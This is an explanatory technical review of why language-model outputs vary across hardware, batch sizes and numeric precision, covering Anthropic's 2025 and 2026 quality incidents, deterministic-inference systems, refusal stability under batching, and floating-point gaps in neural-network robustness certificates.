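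The routing fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of the service that would accept much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users were affected more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

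Customers who reached Claude through other companies had far fewer problems. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Anyone evaluating Sonnet 4 through Google's service that week would almost certainly have missed the fault.

The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to calculated probabilities. The wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and some generated code contained obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

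The missing tokens were the only problem caused by a compiler. Before choosing a token at random, Claude's software keeps the most probable ones, enough to reach a total probability of, say, 99 per cent, and discards the rest. The most probable token should always remain after this step, but sometimes it was missing.

Part of the explanation is a mismatch in precision. Claude calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit format, while the TPU's processors work with 32 bits. XLA, the compiler for these chips, can by default use the higher precision where that is faster, so some operations used 32 bits and others 16. As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4012, which rounds to 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. If one operation finds the maximum in 32 bits and the next uses 16 bits to keep only tokens that reach it, the second operation compares 0.4004 with 0.4012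 and discards the most probable token.

Anthropic's engineers had already noticed missing tokens in December 2024, when the model was set to always choose the most probable one, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But McAllister explains that the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software found the most probable tokens with an approximate operation, which is allowed to miss a few at the bottom of the list. For certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, a miscompilation made this operation return completely wrong results and lose tokens from the top.

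Anthropic restored the earlier code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there. The company then switched to an exact operation and to 32-bit precision for some further steps, accepting a small loss of speed, and worked with the XLA team to repair the compiler. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident record that it updated for users at the time, puts the end of the Haiku 3.5 fault a day later, on 5 September.

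### Why the usual evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first, but these steps did not reveal the faults in time. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), a blog post with extracts from the company's explanation, quotes its admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". The company says this is partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. If a wrong token appears early in a long answer, the model may correct itself, and a benchmark that marks only the final result counts the answer as right.

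Benchmarks are also too coarse to detect rare faults. The routing error at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests. If a fault made that share of a model's answers wrong, a score of 80 per cent on 500 questions would fall to about 79.4 per cent, but chance alone commonly moves such a score by nearly two points. More questions would help, but the evaluation would still miss a routing error if it bypassed the system that distributes users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

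The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared only with certain combinations of preceding and following operations, and switching on debugging tools could also affect whether it appeared. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. The three faults also overlapped, so reports from different users seemed to contradict each other. When complaints increased on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routine change.

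Some outsiders thought that Anthropic had relied too much on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. The code Anthropic published to demonstrate the compiler bug printed the results but did not check them. Hearn's criticism is fair, since comparing the approximate operation with an exact one is simple and needs no language model. But the test would have had to run on a TPU, because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. It would also have needed the right number of simultaneous requests, so a few checks with convenient numbers could easily have missed the bug.

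### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In March and April 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also names three causes, but these were in the product around the model. Anthropic found that the inference layer, the software and hardware that compute the model's answers, was unaffected.

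On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long delays made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change that should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short. Its usual evaluations had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

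The deletion bug was an ordinary programming error, and it got past code reviews, unit tests and automated checks of the whole product. The complaints looked much like those of 2025 because each change affected different users at different times. The 2025 faults also affected answers from Anthropic's API, the interface for other programs, but in 2026 the API worked normally.

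## Different answers from correct arithmetic

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when its compiler and chip work as designed. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change one word of the answer and then the rest of it.

The software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and this deliberate randomness is the most familiar reason that answers vary. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so chance should play no part. Answers can still differ between runs on one machine and between configurations, such as different types of GPU.

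In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured both effects by running three models with greedy decoding on three types of Nvidia GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. Depending on the model and benchmark, the output text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31 to 100 per cent of the problems. Between pairs of runs on the same GPU, up to 25 per cent differed. The researchers also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight sent different prompts. This alone caused up to 37.6 per cent of the results to appear to depend on the GPU.

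### How the order of additions changes

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums that a GPU often adds up in slices.

**Chip type.** The fastest number of slices depends on how many processing units the chip has. The A100 has 108, the L40S has 142, and the H100 that Cooper and colleagues used has 114. For one multiplication, a common rule for choosing the number of slices gave 2 on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. The chips' tensor cores, which are circuits built for matrix multiplication, also round intermediate results in undocumented ways that differ between generations.

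**Number of chips.** Large models run on several GPUs, each computing part of a sum. Two partial sums give the same total in either order, because *a* + *b* always equals *b* + *a*, but with four, the order can change the total. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes work on a program for serving language models, reports that results are consistent on one or two GPUs but that larger groups need modified kernels.

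**Batch size.** Servers process many users' requests together because it is much more efficient. The slices a kernel uses often depend on the size of the whole batch. The number of requests can therefore change the order in which the GPU adds up the sum for one request, although other users' texts never enter that sum. Cooper and colleagues tried twelve batch sizes with Nvidia's standard library. At eleven of them, the result for one request differed from the result when that request was processed alone.

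**Precision.** The number format determines how much the order matters. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, has only 7 bits for the digits, so neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give this example:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

In the first line, the small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up. In the second, each small number is less than half a step, so it is lost to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

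Results can vary between runs of a language model because the batch varies with the load on the server, which a user cannot see or control. In September 2025 researchers at Thinking Machines Lab rejected the explanation engineers had often given, that the variation came from the timing of a GPU's parallel additions. Timing would affect the order of those additions through an instruction called an atomic add, but Willison (2025) quotes the researchers' observation that in a typical pass through a language model "there is usually not a single atomic add present". Without atomic adds, a kernel returns the same result whenever it receives the same batch.

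Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary of this work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. LMSYS tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 50 trials with varying batches, and one prompt produced 18 different outputs.

### When two tokens nearly tie

A different last digit changes the text only if it changes which token comes first. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which the same model, answering the same question, chose "know" in one configuration and "have" in another:

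| Token | Probability in the first run (%) | Probability in the second run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75 | 46.64 |
| have | 43.91 | 46.65 |
| need | 3.18 | 3.39 |

Rounding can erase a lead of almost six percentage points. The model calculates scores first and then converts them into probabilities, and this lead corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the scores. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, the lead was a single rounding step. Cooper and colleagues found that where two GPU types first chose different tokens in BF16, the median difference between the two best scores was also 0.125.

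Such near-ties are uncommon. The median margin in their tests was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and only about 1 per cent of tokens had a margin below 0.1. Changing the GPU type shifted the margin by a median of 0.063 in BF16, and by less than 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic. Greater precision therefore makes flips much rarer, but they do not suddenly stop at any level of precision. Among very small margins, reducing the rounding differences tenfold makes flips about ten times rarer.

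Once a token changes, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in varying batches, with 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

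### One decision or five thousand

A worked example with an invented flip rate shows why length matters. Suppose that a change of configuration has a 0.05 per cent chance of flipping any given token, independently of the others. The chance that an answer of *L* tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^*L*

| Number of decisions | Chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
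| 1,000 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 92% |

At this rate, an image classifier tested on 5,500 photographs would change about three labels. *DeltaNN* found no changed labels on any GPU. But an image classifier makes only one decision per photograph, and a changed label has no effect on the next photograph. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, can make thousands of decisions in one response, and each depends on all the earlier ones. Stable labels from an image classifier are therefore poor evidence that a reasoning model will also be stable.

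Real tokens aren't independent, and the flip rate depends on the model, the text and the change of configuration. Cooper and colleagues estimated flip rates from the measured margins and shifts and put them into the same formula. Their predictions were typically about one and a half times the measured divergence, which is close for such a simple model. The invented rate is low for a change of GPU type in BF16. It would put the first flip at token 2,000 on average, whereas the answers that differed in their tests diverged after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark.

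### Benchmark scores in twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues tested how much these flips affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, two of them reasoning models, on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). The table shows the BF16 results for two of the mathematics benchmarks, AIME'24 (30 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 problems). "Changed" is the share of problems for which the output text was not identical in all 12 configurations, and "spread" is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12, in percentage points.

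| Model | AIME'24 changed (%) | AIME'24 spread | MATH500 changed (%) | MATH500 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 100 | 9.15 | 99.6 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 100 | 4.60 | 100 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 | 1.71 | 90.2 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3 | 1.92 | 77.6 | 0.94 |

The paper's summary describes the largest of these figures as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". This is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst results must have been larger. For 12 results to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart. One AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so the same model with the same weights must have solved at least six more problems in its best configuration than in its worst.

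The small number of problems explains much of this. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so a spread of 1.04 points on 500 problems would become about 4.2 points on 30 equally unstable problems. The AIME'24 problems are also harder, and their answers may be less stable. A difference of a few points between two models on AIME'24 is weak evidence that one is better, particularly if each ran only once and on different hardware.

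With 32-bit arithmetic, the spread on AIME'24 was zero for all four models, and on MATH500 it was at most 0.23 points. This is strong evidence that rounding caused the variation, since the weights, prompts and configurations were otherwise the same. Accuracy showed no clear trend with any individual setting, but token probabilities tended to vary more with smaller batches and with four GPUs instead of two. The effect of GPU count was inconsistent on the A100.

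### Changed wording and changed correctness

Nearly all the MATH500 texts changed for the two reasoning models, but their accuracy varied by only one or two points, so most changes in wording evidently didn't affect the score. If "the" becomes "that", the solution can continue much as before, and a model can also reach the same result by another route. In one of the tests by Cooper and colleagues, only one token in 381,426 positions differed between GPU types, and the final answer was the same on all three.

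As with image classifiers, accuracy can stay the same while the set of correct answers changes. The spread in accuracy shows how far a published score might move, but to know whether particular answers stay correct, a developer has to compare them problem by problem.

The length of an answer can matter too, because users pay for tokens and wait for them. For the reasoning models on AIME'24 in BF16, the length of the answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across the configurations. Researchers trying to shorten these models' reasoning could easily mistake the effect of a hardware change for an improvement.

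### Does averaging over repeated runs suffice?

Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at random, running the benchmark several times and reporting the average with error bars. They tested this in six configurations, which differed in batch size and the number of GPUs. Each model attempted every AIME'24 problem 16 times and, in a second test, 64 times. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of the average score across configurations fell from 1.72 points with 16 runs to 0.37 with 64. The spread fell for both reasoning models in all three number formats, on average to about half, as expected for independent random errors when the number of runs quadruples.

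With 64 runs, that model's spread was larger in 32-bit arithmetic (0.74 points) than in BF16. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems. The result also suggests that much of the remaining variation came from the deliberate sampling. The effects of sampling and rounding are hard to separate, because a token changed by rounding can alter the rest of the answer, much as another random draw would.

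Averaging is therefore probably enough for comparing models, provided there are enough runs and no configuration is systematically worse. It takes a lot of computation for reasoning models. With the study's limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, 64 runs of 30 problems can use up to 63 million tokens for one model in one configuration. If a compiler bug lowers a model's accuracy on one type of chip, more runs on that chip only give a more precise estimate of the lower accuracy. A tester has to compare averages from different configurations to notice the bug.

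An average doesn't help someone who needs to reproduce a particular answer, such as an engineer looking for a bug that appears only in certain batches or an auditor checking what a system told a customer. They need inference (running the trained model) to be deterministic.

### What deterministic answers cost

The simplest remedy is to do everything in 32 bits, which takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each to 32 just before use. It needs 34 per cent less memory than full 32-bit inference, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers differed between configurations. The chips still add in different orders, but the remaining differences are usually too small to change a token.

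Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, have adopted the idea. LMSYS reports a 61.5 per cent slowdown for the original version. It found that with two of SGLang's three attention kernels, SGLang's own version took 34 per cent longer on average than normal operation. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second with batch-invariant kernels. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second, but when one of them required a deterministic answer, the rate fell to 415 because all eleven had to use the slower kernels.

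Even these deterministic modes do not always give identical results. A server may also split a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request, and either can change the order of additions. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the complete lists of token scores bit by bit under such changes. Three of the four deterministic set-ups of vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every category of comparison with Gemma 3 4B. One vLLM set-up matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches.

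Their own program, Vosti, fixes the choice of kernels in advance, regardless of load. Computer-checked proofs cover its request scheduling and kernels but assume that the compiler is correct. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' ordinary modes. Qin and colleagues point out that a deterministic system could return the same wrong scores every time.

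LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, avoids slowing down every request. It generates tokens with the usual fast kernels, then checks them in groups of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from the checked version. Users see only checked tokens. In the mixed batch of eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request needed a deterministic answer, it recomputed at most 11 per cent of the tokens and was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of eight tests.

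ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues presented in September 2026, aims to make different types of GPU produce identical results, which neither batch-invariant kernels nor LLM-42 does. It fixes the order of additions for each size of matrix and computes in 32 bits without tensor cores, using an instruction that rounds identically on all three GPU types. In the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, ReproFuse eliminated all differences between GPU types except on one problem. Cooper and colleagues traced that difference to the attention step, where the model relates each token to earlier ones. ReproFuse doesn't yet control the kernels for that step. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but its matrix multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long as less precise ones on tensor cores when generating tokens, and 5.6 times as long when reading prompts.

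### Refusals

Safety evaluations often test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a flipped token near the start of an answer could turn a refusal into compliance. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for such changes by varying the batch size at temperature 0. In the first experiment, with three small models, the automatic scoring changed for 0.51 per cent of the safety prompts and 0.14 per cent of the ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. One reviewer then checked 63 of the changed results by hand and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had worded its refusal differently. The corrected rate was about 0.16 per cent, so the automatic scores are weak evidence that safety behaviour is especially fragile.

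A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change more often than others. The rate ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent, and changes from compliance to refusal (159) were more common than the reverse (81). These figures come from automatic scoring without the manual check, so the true rates may be lower. A third experiment varied which other requests were in the batch. It found no overall effect but could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 changes between compliance and refusal, 28 were towards compliance.

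The clearest evidence that batching caused the changes comes from a test of 55 prompts whose answers had changed before. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 answers changed again, while with batch-invariant kernels none did and all the texts stayed identical. The prompts were chosen because their answers were unstable, so 22 out of 55 can't be used to estimate how common such changes are.

Larsen (2025) reports much higher rates in *The Instability of Safety*. Four models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, and another language model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 0, the label changed between repeats for 5 to 12 per cent of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, where sampling is deliberately random, it changed for 13 to 24 per cent. Larsen's rates are higher partly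 because the study counted a request as unstable if any of its five answers received a different label, including a change between refusal and partial compliance.

The judge also labelled identical answers inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer all five times at temperature 0 for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of them (5.8 per cent). If the judge was equally unreliable on the other requests, its inconsistency alone would account for about 51 of that model's 81 changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was only 0.2 per cent, so most of that model's roughly 45 changes probably came from real differences in the text.

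For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer at temperature 0 received the same label as the majority of five answers in 98.7 per cent of cases. At temperature 1, agreement fell to 90.3 per cent with one answer and 94.8 per cent with three. The majority label can be the wrong summary for safety even if it is measured perfectly, because a model that refuses a dangerous request four times out of five still complies once. Evaluations that repeat prompts would do better to report how often the model complies. Neither study included the much larger models that most people use or compared refusals across types of GPU.

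## What a robustness proof covers

Repeated runs can show how often rounding changes an answer, but only for the inputs tested. A robustness certificate proves that a network is locally robust at an input *x*, meaning that *f*(*x*′; *θ*) gives the same label as *f*(*x*; *θ*) for every *x*′ within a distance *δ* of *x*. The proof applies to *f*, the theoretical model, not to *r*, the deployed model that computes the answers people use.

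A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies an input whose label can change within the distance, and complete if it also settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. They overestimate how much a change to the input can affect the network's output, so they fail to certify some inputs that are robust.

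### A small certificate

Take a classifier with two input numbers and two classes, A and B. The score for A is 3*x*₁ and the score for B is 4*x*₂ + 0.1. For the input (0.6, 0.3), the scores are 1.8 and 1.3, so the label is A. The margin is A's lead over B:

*m*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ − 0.1 = 0.5

Moving the input by a straight-line distance *d* changes the margin by at most √(3² + 4²) × *d*, or 5*d*, so the label stays the same for every distance below 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The radius cannot be larger, because lowering *x*₁ by 0.06 and raising *x*₂ by 0.08 moves the input by exactly 0.1 and makes both scores 1.62.

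Now suppose that the classifier runs on a device where rounding can shift the margin by up to *e*. If the device computes a margin of 0.5, the exact margin may be only 0.5 − *e*. At an input a distance *d* away, the exact margin may be lower by another 5*d*, and rounding there may take off *e* again. The label on the device is certain to stay the same only if

0.5 − 5*d* − 2*e* > 0, or *d* < (0.5 − 2*e*) / 5

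With an *e* of 0.01, the radius shrinks from 0.1 to 0.096. With an *e* of 0.25, nothing is left to certify.

The sums in a real network are much longer. *TAO* (2025) derives a standard limit on the rounding error of a sum of *n* numbers:

error ≤ (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*) × (sum of the absolute values)

Here *u* is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit on the error is about 0.006. In a 16-bit format with a *u* of 2⁻¹¹, it is about 95, although the total cannot exceed 100. The actual error would usually be far smaller, but a proof must cover the worst case.

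### From the theoretical model to the device

Suppose a verifier has certified a picture for *f*, but a phone running the network computes *r*, whose scores differ slightly from *f*'s. The phone's label is safe only if the difference is too small to cancel *f*'s margin at every input within the certified distance. An ordinary certificate doesn't limit this difference, so the guarantee for *f* doesn't carry over to *r*.

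A property of *f* can fail for *r* even in a one-line program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to the sums in a layer. SoftSign divides *x* by |*x*| + 1. In exact arithmetic, its result never falls as *x* rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when *x* rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

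The certificate can also be wrong about *f* itself, because most verifiers round too. One remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, by Tsao and Talbot, reports that some verifiers do this only in part. PyRAT, for example, rounds in the safe direction on ordinary processors, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over the direction. Tsao and Talbot built a verifier, JET, that rounds safely on a GPU. Their preliminary experiments also found unsound results from several leading verifiers. But JET describes the network with equations between real numbers, so even a faultless JET proof applies only to *f*.

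### Certificates with counterexamples

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ignoring rounding error makes verifiers unsound in practice. They trained two small networks to resist adversarial inputs, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs, and certified pictures with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. MIPVerify uses mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each neuron has a variable that is 0 if its output is zero and 1 if its output is positive. A commercial solver searches for the smallest margin within the allowed distance of the picture, and MIPVerify certifies the picture if that margin is positive.

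Jia and Rinard ran the networks with five convolution kernels, two on an ordinary processor and three on an Nvidia GPU. They used 32 pictures for each network, giving 320 combinations of network, kernel and picture. In 82 of these, they found an altered picture within the certified distance of the original that received a different label. This happened in 32 of the 64 combinations for a GPU kernel based on the Winograd method, which is faster but less precise, and in 8 to 18 for each of the other kernels. Whether a certificate holds can therefore depend on the kernel, even on the same chip.

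The certified pictures were test images whose brightness Jia and Rinard had adjusted until MIPVerify could only just certify them. The label given by *f* would probably have changed just beyond the certified distance, so most of these certificates overstated the safe distance by very little. Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a distance of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the error is equally small in every network.

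Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the digits. It certified 29 of the 32 original pictures but none of the adjusted ones, so its overestimates prevented wrong certifications here. It certified wrongly only on a network they designed to make it do so.

### Exact arithmetic in the verifier

Since MIPVerify's solver rounds as well, these failures could come from either side. A verifier that calculates exactly would remove its own errors, but Szász and colleagues argue that this doesn't make its certificates valid for the deployed model. The order of operations depends on the environment, for instance on the chip or the number of requests in a batch, and the verifier cannot read that order off the weights. Three numbers are enough to show the problem in 64-bit arithmetic:

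(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³

2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2

The exact total of 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 is 2⁵³ + 2. An exact verifier could prove that the total is greater than 2⁵³ + 1, but a device that adds from left to right would still return a smaller number. Interval arithmetic can fail in the same way. If the verifier adds the two ones first, nothing needs rounding, so both limits are 2⁵³ + 2 and the left-to-right result lies outside them.

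Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier has to account for the deployment environment, and that existing verifiers don't do so adequately. They also show that someone can build a network to behave differently in one specific environment.

### What happens with ordinary models

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested an existing certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so any false certificate it issues must come from rounding in the network's execution. The three networks, which classify digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

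Murray collected 30 false certificates for each network, but at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Researchers normally evaluate these networks at distances of 0.141 to 0.3, which are at least 70,000 times larger. At those normal distances, Murray searched around every certified test picture for another picture with a different label and found none. The search could have missed some, but the result makes sense because the rounding errors are tiny and most test pictures pass the check by a wide margin.

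However, the certifier never checks that the errors are tiny. Murray altered the digit network's weights to make the errors large, which lowered its accuracy only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at a distance of 0.3, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 204 certificates were false for the altered clothing network, and at least 370 for the altered photograph network.

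For ordinary 32-bit models, the proof lacks a step, but the published counterexamples came from researchers searching at the very edge of what a verifier could certify. None is an ordinary picture with a false certificate at a normal distance. A developer who trained the network can reasonably treat the gap as a small risk compared with, say, a faulty conversion, but one who accepts a stranger's network because it comes with a certificate cannot. Lower precision widens the gap. When Murray ran the same three networks in a 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at distances of up to 0.009, which is no longer negligible beside 0.141.

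### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's remedy extends the calculation from the small example to networks with many layers. In that example, the margin changed by at most 5 for each unit of distance. Such a limit is a Lipschitz constant, *L*. For a deep network, the certifier works out a safe upper limit from the most that each layer can stretch its input. It certifies an input if, for every competing class,

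computed margin − *L* × *δ* − (*E*₁ + *E*₂) > 0

*E*₁ allows for rounding at the input itself, and *E*₂ allows for rounding at any input within *δ* of it. They take the place of 2*e* in the example. The certifier calculates them layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives and adds some of its own, in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The certifier also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

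A larger *L* can't replace the allowances. Rounding can move two outputs apart by a fixed amount however close together their inputs are, so no limit per unit of distance can cover it.

The proof assumes that the device rounds every multiplication and addition to the nearest representable number. It covers any order of addition, which answers part of the objection by Szász and colleagues, but the version Murray checked by computer fixes one order. The main version also assumes that the device keeps numbers very close to zero. TensorFlow replaces them with zero in 32-bit arithmetic, as do Apple's graphics processors. Murray extends the theory to such systems, but without a computer-checked proof. Murray's work does not cover fused operations, kernels written for particular hardware or low-precision accelerators, including the tensor cores on which many language models run.

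Murray evaluated the method on networks with about 216,000 to 4.2 million weights. All were dense networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. None were convolutional networks or transformers. The table gives the share of test inputs that the certifier could certify, first for exact arithmetic and then for 32-bit execution. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used measurements from that run to replace some of the worst-case assumptions.

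| Test data | Distance | Exact arithmetic (%) | 32-bit, worst case (%) | 32-bit, with measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
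| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Few certificates are lost except on the colour photographs. The photographs contain more numbers, which makes the inputs larger and increases the possible rounding error, and the distance to certify is smaller. The size of the network does not explain the difference, because the network for characters in 62 classes has the same hidden layers as the photograph network but lost only about one percentage point.

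These figures count lost certificates, but the formula also gives a rough estimate of the lost radius. An allowance of *E* for rounding shortens the radius by *E* / *L*. Using the averages that Murray reports for the worst-case method, the reduction is about 8 per cent of the tested distance for the characters in 62 classes, or 0.024 out of 0.3. For the photographs, it is 109 per cent, so the estimated reduction is larger than the distance to be certified. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing.

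Computer-checked proofs cover the main theory but not the Python program that applies it. Murray compared part of the program's output with that of the earlier, formally verified certifier and found that the two matched.

### Other ways to include the arithmetic

The verifier GPUPoly, part of the ERAN toolkit, accounts for rounding at each multiplication in its own analysis. Its developers say its certificates hold for any order of addition. Murray accepts that claim without testing it and counts ERAN among the sound verifiers, but Szász and colleagues don't regard any existing verifier as sound for deployed networks.

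GPUPoly's allowances for rounding error add up quickly. In Murray's comparison on five image networks, GPUPoly's standard 32-bit version verified 90 per cent of the test images for the digit network, but at most 0.02 per cent for each of the other four. Murray then modified GPUPoly to calculate in 64 bits and make a smaller allowance for 32-bit rounding than a sound proof needs. Even with the smaller allowance, it kept only 1.3 to 70 per cent of its exact-arithmetic results on those four networks.

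Mixed-integer programming can also account for rounding. FMIPVerify, which Murray reviews, uses intervals of real numbers to represent the possible results of floating-point operations, and gives the solver a network built from those intervals. If the smallest margin is positive, the proof then covers both the rounded and the exact results. Its developers evaluated it on images of digits and clothing reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, using networks at most about a tenth the size of Murray's. Jia and Rinard had already pointed out that such intervals depend on how the kernels calculate, so switching to Winograd convolution or a 16-bit format either invalidates the proof or requires a new analysis. They recommended that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

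A third option is to verify the program instead of the formula. Manino and colleagues wrote networks as C code and ran eight general-purpose C verifiers on them, which follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic operation by operation. Their benchmark has 912 tasks with known answers, from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict on 11 per cent of the tasks, a wrong one on 3 per cent and none on the rest, so more than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Even a correct proof about the C code would apply to the compiled program only if the compiler preserved the code's meaning, which a setting such as fast-math does not guarantee.

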